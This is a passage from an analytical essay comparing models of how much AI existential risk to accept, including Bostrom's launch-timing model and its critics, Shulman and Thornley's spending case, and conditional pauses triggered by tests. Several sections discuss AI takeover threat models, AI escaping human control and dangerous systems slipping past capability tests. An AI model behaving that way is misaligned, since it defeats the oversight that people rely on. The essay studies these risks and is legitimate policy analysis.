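Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. That is seven times the actual loss, so either people gave up far too little or the method overstates what they would pay.

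Covid was also already causing deaths when people changed their behaviour. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that the deaths and the costs of preventing them were clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what to spend the money on. He also asks whether human extinction is the same loss as the sum of the individual deaths. A disease that kills 0.3% of people and a 0.3% chance that everyone dies have the same expected death toll, but only the second could end the species. If extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, that would justify spending more to reduce AI risk than the Covid figures suggest.

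Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks instead at what governments spend on defence against asteroids, which also threaten whole countries or the whole planet. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on this from 2015 to 2024. Suppose it spent a generous $3 billion and this halved the risk, cutting the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population within ten years by about 1 in 83,000. The country would have paid about $750,000 for each life it expected to save, a tenth of the value Jones uses. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $7,500 a person.

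Paying little for protection might only mean that it was cheap. Someone who pays $10 for a smoke alarm might gladly have paid $100. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that each further dollar would have bought as much safety as the last, and says that the estimated value of a life would be higher without that assumption. Chevalier also accepts that Jones's figures may describe what governments should spend. The asteroid budget is better evidence of what they are likely to spend, especially when much of the benefit goes to other countries. People who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected themselves, and governments that bought vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. But money that prevents human extinction also protects countries that refused to contribute.

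### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley's chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They hold that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, whether or not one accepts that view. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their risk figures mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion is more than half of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is around ten times the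 chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go on defences against pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water. Up to $10 billion would go on AI safety and governance. They think the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value that reduction step by step:

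1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of all people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

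Americans already alive would receive about 80% of this, or $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting the next generation. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. When they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million for that year and a discount rate of 3%, they put the benefits at over twenty times the cost.

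The assumptions about money are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a guess. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what a 0.1-point reduction means but gives little evidence that the package would achieve it. On their most cautious values, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of their baseline. If the true baseline were a tenth as high, the package would have to remove a third of the risk to break even.

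The AI part costs so little that it can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk by less. On the same values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. The evidence is weaker, though, because AI has no record comparable to that of pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures by pointing to how often pandemics as bad as Covid-19 occur, and they argue that preventing those alone would justify the cost.

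### Counting everyone who might ever live

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that took the impersonal view and treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. They think no democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy, because most citizens would stop supporting it.

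This is plausible as a prediction about voters, but less convincing as an objection to caring about future people. Someone can give future people full weight and still think there are limits to what a government may force anyone to sacrifice. People who believe that strangers abroad matter as much as their neighbours often accept such limits.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the more extreme policy would add little, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. They suggest that governments fund extra measures such as refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. Even $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

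Their claim about diminishing returns is reasonable if research and better security can remove most of the danger. If only a very long and expensive pause works, the cheap measures could leave most of the risk in place. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, thinks that drastically slowing AI is the only known method at present. That is too strong if the security and monitoring that Kraus recommends do any good, but Jones's model does have a gap here, because it assumes that safety spending never slows AI down. Lashkari similarly points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. A calculation that assumes AI's benefits arrive on schedule leaves out what people would lose by waiting.

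### From money to lives

An argument for spending money to reduce a risk does not automatically justify dangerous measures against the same risk. Placing a higher value on life makes spending easier to justify, because the benefit is in lives and the cost is in dollars. A dangerous measure also endangers lives, so a higher value on life increases its benefit and its harm in the same proportion.

At a baseline risk of 1%, the ban from the earlier example leads to two and a half times as many expected deaths as it prevents. At $10 million a life, it costs $50,000 a person and is worth $20,000. At $14.2 million, it costs $71,000 and is worth $28,400. Valuing lives more highly raises both figures in proportion, so the ban's break-even risk stays the same. By contrast, $100 billion of safety research could be worth it at a risk of 0.1%.

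A government can also fund research for a year and stop if it isn't helping, but it can't try out a war on a small scale first. In Jones's formula, spending more can never increase the risk from AI. Chevalier warns, however, that costly limits on American AI could lead other countries to act in ways that increase that risk. Threats of force might also increase it if they lead a rival to hide its project and speed it up.

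Counting future generations makes some dangerous measures look better, as Yudkowsky's remark about survivors suggests. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term prospects this century at about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the chance of a full-scale war. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, a small reduction in AI risk might therefore be worth a considerable danger of war. Shulman and Thornley make their argument without counting future generations, so accepting their argument gives no reason to accept that trade.

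## The view that AI's benefits justify accepting a high risk

Bostrom gives the most weight to something Jones's model leaves out, which is what people lose while they wait for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their title that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades and superintelligence might change that.

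He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for nothing. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation is far more dangerous than any single day of waiting, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

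The paper came out in February 2026 and surprised many people who knew Bostrom's earlier work. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity more likely to survive, because so many people might live in the future. In the new paper he takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he said might never get done.

### Where the 97% comes from

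Bostrom subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73 to estimate that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He then assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

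Suppose that launching superintelligence, meaning putting it into use, kills everyone immediately with probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%*

Even with a 90% chance that everyone dies, people would live another 140 years on average, more than three times the 40 they can expect now. This calculation applies the tolerable-risk formula given at the start, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

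The limit depends heavily on how much medicine would improve after a successful launch. If better medicine added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good, and to 93% if life were ten times as good.

A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper took the first result to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that saying so "would risk being highly misleading". He meant only that, under the paper's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is no higher than that, and he pointed out that the calculation ignores fairness and treats every extra year as equally valuable. He had included the calculation because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied that even modest risks would lower life expectancy. But the critic's reading is understandable, since the paper's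 table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

The copy of the paper on his website calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum copy calls it "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because nobody can yet test the assumption about medicine.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. One forum reader considered a case in which only about 3,000 billionaires get it. The average gain would then be less than five hours per person, and the highest risk worth taking for the average person would be about 1 in 78,000.

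### How long to wait

The calculation is more realistic if the patient can wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the AI is launched, which corresponds to an average remaining lifespan of 40 years without it. Safety research lowers the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers that risk by more than it raises the risk of dying from other causes first.

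Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year makes the launch about two percentage points safer. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and since the launch would have succeeded with 80% probability, this lowers their chance of benefiting by about two points. The gain and loss are nearly equal, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait makes the launch five points safer and the chance of dying first offsets only about 1.25 of those points, so it is worth waiting much longer.

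The exact rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch (1 ÷ 40), *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1 ÷ 1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. The second column of the table comes from this rule, and the other columns give the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 95% |
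|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4, apparently by repeating the neighbouring figure. A forum reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake.)

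An early launch is best when the risk falls either very fast or very slowly. If it falls fast, people should wait until it is low, but that happens soon. If it falls slowly, many of them would die waiting for a safer launch. The best delay is longest at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50%, it is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and under two years if it falls by 90%.

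In the model's slow case, where safety improves by only 1% a year, the best policy for people now alive is to launch AI with a 69% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept these numbers and still object, because they want humanity to survive and the model counts only the years of life that existing people can expect.

The model's recommended delay shrinks during the wait because the risk falls. A three-year delay would therefore not be followed by another three years, and so on forever, as one forum reader worried. Bostrom still worries about endless postponement, because people tend to put off a frightening step whenever its date arrives, and because the decision might always rest with people healthy enough to prefer waiting.

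Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already proposed a simpler rule, which is to wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background rate of death or disaster. If safety means the chance that a launch succeeds, then in the earlier example safety is 80% when the risk is 20%. It is rising by two points a year at that point, a proportional rate of 2.5%. The background death rate is also 2.5%, so under this rule the launch should happen then. The more detailed model gives nearly the same answer.

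But the background rate in Binder's model comes from dangers to humanity as a whole that a safe superintelligence could remove, and these are probably much rarer than ordinary deaths. If they amounted to 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the best delay in the example would be 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 1%. Binder also points out that a developer may accept more risk than is good for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique could then increase the danger, by making the risk low enough for that developer to launch but still too high for everyone else.

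### Counting later years for less

The 97% limit assumes that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this by discounting later years, at 3% a year in his middle case. Discounting removes most of the value of living for centuries but very little of the loss from dying soon, so it usually favours a later launch.

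He also allows for diminishing returns from a longer life. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, though their life expectancy would be the same. In his middle case, which follows research in health economics, a life twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much, so they would be right to refuse. But life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which would justify more risk.

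The next table shows how these changes affect the choice between launching now and never launching. The paper states the 97% and 33% limits, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, later years discounted at 3% | 44% |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 72% |
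| The same, with diminishing returns as well | 61% |
| 60 years, all counted equally | 33% |
| 60 years, later years discounted at 3% | 15% |

These figures are still high compared with most estimates of AI risk. But applying an ordinary discount rate is enough to cut the best-known figure by more than half. Someone who applies that rate and also expects modest medical progress should refuse a one-in-five risk.

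The same adjustments change the best delay.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Years counted equally | 3% discount | And life twice as good | And diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
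| 50%, falling by 1% | No delay | 29.1 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that none of this overturns the basic result. That is fair when safety research makes rapid progress, since the second row barely changes. But when progress is slow, changing the discount rate can move the best delay from zero to 29 years, and reasonable people disagree about which rate to use.

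The prospect of a better life after launch raises the risk worth accepting only up to a limit, because people must survive the launch to enjoy that life. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, launching immediately is a mistake at any risk above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch when life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want that life to start sooner.

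### Why a late pause does more than an early one

The pace of safety research will probably change once someone builds AGI. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their findings will carry over to AGI. Afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions, and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

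In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, or 23% in total. If there is then a pause before AGI is put into wide use, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first four months of the pause remove 30% of the risk that remained when AGI arrived, a larger share than the previous five years removed. After 1.3 years the pause has removed 48%, and five more years would raise that only to about 60%.

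The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%, nine months if it is 20%, and under four months if it is 5%. These figures assume the 3% discount, the doubled quality of life and diminishing returns.

If people could also speed up development, the best choice at a starting risk of 50% would be to skip all five years of development and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%, but people would avoid five years in which the average person has about a 12% chance of dying. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, speeding up no longer helps, and the best choice is to let the five years pass and then wait another 2.2 years.

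The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress, and the figure of 70% a year is an assumption. Bostrom's reasons for expecting faster progress are sensible, but they don't show how much faster progress would be or that a dangerous system would be safe to study. If the burst didn't come, people who had hurried would have given up years of research and gained little from the pause.

Someone also has to be able to stop AI development at the right moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any such lead is now only a few months, which is too short for many of the pauses in his tables. He suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance. A badly designed pause could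 drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He also says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Tests and other ways of living longer

Nobody will know the exact risk when deciding whether to launch, so another version of the model adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The decision-maker can launch early if the system keeps passing, and has reason to wait if it fails repeatedly.

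Tests always help in the model, even when they lead to a riskier launch. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Better medicine from a source other than superintelligence would weaken the case for haste. If the death rate before launch fell to the level he expects superintelligence to bring, the best pause in one scenario with a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. If the death rate doubled, perhaps because weaker AI had made the world more dangerous, the best pause with a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

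One forum reader complained that Bostrom models this possibility without estimating how likely it is, even though he says it could push the launch back considerably. The complaint is a good one, because someone who expects treatments for ageing within 30 years has much less reason to gamble now. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, but said it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause late.

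### Who gains from an early launch

People with little time left to live gain the most from an early launch. In the basic model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, a person who expects to live 10 more years should favour launching once the risk is down to about 48%, while a person who expects to live 60 more years should wait until it falls to 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first person would wait four months and the second nearly 13 years.

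Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching AI earlier, because sick and poor people have less to lose and often less time to wait. He considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young have the most at stake and the best launch date is much later. He rejects it because old people now live with illness and loneliness that medicine developed with AI might remove. Many old people value their remaining time even when they are ill. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

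That study shows that very old people value their remaining time, but not that they would risk it for a chance of living for centuries. The patients were reluctant to trade even a few weeks for better health, which could equally suggest that they would refuse such a gamble.

### Children, strangers and the survival of the world

Most of the criticism concerns people the model leaves out. Oliver Habryka argued in the forum discussion that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance, because if only existing people matter and only AI can save them from death, they should obviously gamble on AI. He wanted the paper to state this assumption prominently. Bostrom asked whether it could be more prominent than in the title, which says the paper is about "existing people". Habryka answered that existing people also care about humanity's future, so a paper about their interests shouldn't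 leave that out.

Habryka is right that the title doesn't settle the matter. A person-affecting view can count what living people want for their children and the world, as well as how long and how pleasantly they live. But counting only existing people doesn't by itself determine how much risk is acceptable. With a 60-year life expectancy and a 3% discount rate, the same view rules out any risk above 15%.

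Habryka also asked what would have happened if every earlier generation had reasoned this way. A generation with 40 years left would have accepted a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can reply that the people who were never born would have lost nothing. Most people would probably find that hard to accept, especially since they would never have been born themselves.

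Bostrom called the view only one component of a more plausible position, and said that governments give even less weight to people in the distant future, or in other countries, than his model gives to everyone alive. Habryka pointed to plans for nuclear waste that cover hundreds of years. He also expected that politicians, if asked, would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone otherwise lived happily and nobody died early. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on current citizens than on such plans, and may even leave future generations worse off by borrowing.

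Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. These points make it doubtful that most people give future generations full weight, but people may still give them some weight.

Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. In the paper, Bostrom argues that people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake may be roughly balanced by people who would hurry for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives already alive. Bostrom agreed that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which the paper does not provide.

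Even mild concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. The reader who found the mistake in the table also calculated the effect of people giving up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best delay for purely selfish people is eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Every delay in the basic table rises by at least four years. This is probably the most useful reply to the paper, because it keeps the paper's model and shows that a little concern for the future is enough to change the advice.

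### Gambling with other people's lives

The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A surgical patient agrees to risk only their own life, but a failed launch would kill everyone, including children and people who had refused to take the risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes this his main complaint. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

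Häggström also calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the advice as merely the result of a calculation. He says some of the models favour launching at once even when the risk is 95%, but this is true only of the simplest timing model, and only if safety research makes no progress. His worry about how people will use the paper is still reasonable. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the line about the harbour without the assumptions behind them, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

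On consent, Bostrom told Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that an analysis of the odds can still inform it. He added that the processes that decide the real outcome will probably not be fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to try to influence them. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result, just as good odds don't permit a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient.

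Another critic asked readers to imagine killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The critic thought nearly everyone would find this monstrous, though it gives the average person the same odds as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Killing 97% for certain is arguably the better option, since the survivors could have children and humanity would continue. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same, and that some people object to such unequal results even when everyone had the same chance. His first point is weaker when the people advancing the technology believe it will probably kill everyone.

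## The view that moderate risk calls for limited or conditional measures

Many people who work on AI risk think a catastrophe is quite possible but that humanity will probably survive. They accept neither Yudkowsky's near-certainty nor Bostrom's case for an early launch. The philosopher Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and has put his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He wants governments and companies to take many measures at once that would each help a little, including safety research, monitoring of computing power, and ways to slow AI development once AI systems do most of it.

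MacAskill thinks the global ban proposed in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is very unlikely to happen and might do harm. Halting the leading companies could let others catch up, and if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more companies would be competing. He also worries that putting all AI development under one authority could help a small group seize power.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends the book to general readers but rejects its remedies because he doubts that doom is nearly certain. He is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he expects the world to change first. He thinks researchers will probably have much more capable AI to help them, and more experience of systems that misbehave in damaging ways. He expects this to give people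 many chances to lower the risk, so he favours fairly incremental measures. Even so, he thinks developers should have to keep the probability of extinction extremely low, and that they are not on track to be justifiably confident that it is.

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gives a much lower figure in an essay against the book. For misaligned AI to kill or disempower everyone, five things have to happen. The blogger estimates the probability of each, assuming that the ones before it have happened:

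1. Someone builds superintelligent agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
3. More advanced alignment methods fail too (30%).
4. People don't shut the AI down after a near miss (40%).
5. The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

Multiplying these gives 2.6%. The blogger puts the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from other uses of AI at about 8%, calls the situation dire, and wants the world to do much more about it.

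Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, praised the essay but objected to multiplying the probabilities, because the failures could have a common cause. For example, if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the third and fourth probabilities to 70% each gives a total of 10.6%, four times the original figure. The blogger tried to account for such connections, but it is easy to underestimate them.

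### Why milder measures look better when survival is likely

An earlier example compared two measures. A ban removes 20% of the AI risk but carries a 10% chance of a war that kills half of all people, while a milder package removes 16% of the risk and causes no war. If the baseline risk is 10%, each person's chance of survival is 90% with neither measure, 87.4% with the ban and 91.6% with the package. The ban reduces AI risk more, but most of the people killed in such a war would otherwise have survived.

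With these numbers, the ban is better than doing nothing if the baseline is above about 21%, but better than the package only if the baseline is above 62.5%. Someone who puts the baseline at 40%, the top of MacAskill's range, could therefore think the ban is better than doing nothing and still choose the package.

Nobody knows how much milder measures would achieve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would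 have got from the company's services in that time, but the transition still takes 18 months. Also slowing the work on capabilities, for the same loss to customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

This supports the idea that a mild measure can provide most of the available gain, but Gan considers no delay longer than 12 months, so the comparison leaves out the long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The estimates also come from a scenario in which safety research works fairly well, and even there a 51% risk remains.

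MacAskill expects the early part of any slowdown to do the most good. If the value of a slowdown grows with the logarithm of the time available, extending the period of rapid AI self-improvement from six months to a year does as much good as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

One critic replied that long pauses may be worth more than this if people have to solve several problems and can't afford to fail at any of them. In the critic's example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years is

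*1 − 1 ÷ 2^(1 + x/10)*

The chance of solving one such problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But the chance of solving all four is 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. Here the second decade adds slightly more than the first, so stopping after a short pause would give up much of the benefit.

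### Pauses that depend on a test

A conditional pause takes effect only when tests show that AI has reached an agreed level of danger. For example, a regulator might test whether a system can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. If the system could do 80% of the necessary tasks with 80% reliability, its developer would have to pause until the developer could show that the danger was under control.

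Like Bostrom, supporters expect researchers to learn more from a later pause, when they have more capable systems to study. Clearer evidence of danger might also make governments willing to pause for longer, and companies would give up nothing until a test went badly. But companies could try to game the test, and a system might become dangerous before the test detects it. Regulators could make such a miss less likely by setting the trigger low, but this would cause more false alarms.

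Conditional pauses can be long. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post on pausing, describes an approach in which developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk, and would stop again before going beyond that point. This cycle of pauses and small advances could last for decades.

In a plan that Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates to January 2026, MacAskill proposes a much shorter pause. The United States would commit in advance to pausing for one month once an expert panel decided that AI was about to speed up technological progress dramatically. Countries that verifiably paused as well could send delegates to a convention to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons and other urgent matters, and the convention could extend the pause. A leading country might well accept a month's delay, but only if it was more than a month ahead. The panel would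 also have to recognise the right moment.

Tom Davidson, who has written several papers with MacAskill, would rather have an international pause in two years than one now. He thinks the later pause could plausibly be ten times as useful for some problems, because AI might be able to help solve them by then. But he accepts that arguing over the best date could make any pause less likely.

### When waiting for a warning is better

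An example with invented numbers shows what a conditional pause can gain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise it is safe, so the baseline risk is 10%. A five-year pause would cut the risk in the hard case from 50% to 10%. But by delaying medicine and causing other problems, the pause would do as much harm as four percentage points of AI risk, or about 320 million expected deaths.

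A test will be ready in a year, before AI becomes dangerous. If AI is hard to control, the test gives a warning 90% of the time. If AI is safe, it gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Governments that wait for the test and pause only after a warning have a 26% chance of pausing, with 18% from correct warnings and 8% from false alarms.

| Policy | Remaining AI risk | Expected cost of pausing, in points of risk | Total |
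|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Pause now | 2% | 4 | 6 |
| Pause only after a warning | 2.8% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| The same, but half of the warnings come too late | 6.4% | 1.0 | 7.4 |

Waiting for the test is the best policy if its warnings come before the AI escapes human control. It leaves slightly more AI risk than pausing now but will probably avoid a pause altogether. Waiting is better than pausing now only if at least 70% of the warnings come in time.

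The best policy also depends on the baseline risk. Suppose this risk varies with the chance that AI is hard to control. If warnings arrive in time, governments should never pause when the baseline risk is below about 0.6%, should wait for the test when it is between 0.6% and 25%, and should pause at once when it is higher. If half of the warnings come too late, waiting is best only between about 1.4% and 7%. A moderate risk estimate can therefore favour a conditional pause, but someone who distrusts the test should be ready to pause immediately at a much lower risk.

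Governments could also pause now and resume after a year if the test found no danger. If a one-year pause does a fifth as much harm as a five-year one, the total is 4.4 points, only slightly worse than waiting, and the warning can't come too late. This works only if researchers can run the test without first building more capable systems. Supporters of conditional pauses tend to doubt that they can, because they expect to learn most from the systems that an immediate pause would prevent.

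### Harm that cannot be undone

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. In the paper's model, nobody can scale the technology back down, so going slowly has extra value because it leaves people free to keep it at a low level if bad news arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator overseeing a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They recommend a speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case, and that, under certain conditions, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace later. The proof assumes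 that the regulator can enforce the limit, which would be difficult if some of the companies were in other countries.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a model to show that irreversible harm can justify very slow adoption. In the model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, after an average of 20 years. If it does, each industry using it has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and then suffers continuing damage worth one to five times its output.

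People become more optimistic for every year that passes without a disaster. After *t* such years, the probability that one is still to come is

*0.2 × e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−0.05t))*

This falls from 20% to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. Industries with the least potential for harm should adopt first and the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves by 1.8 points more. Their formula implies that no industry should switch for about the first 18 years at the slower rate of improvement, or the first nine at the faster rate, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old.

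A more promising technology should take longer to adopt fully, because a more capable technology also does more damage if it goes wrong. And when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little.

Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and some of these fit AI poorly. They assume that a hidden danger is equally likely to appear in any year, however capable the technology has become. If AI is dangerous only above a certain level of ability, decades of safe use below that level would be much less reassuring. They also assume that wider use teaches people nothing extra about the danger. Joshua Gans (2024) takes up the same question and, according to Li Gan's summary, finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption.

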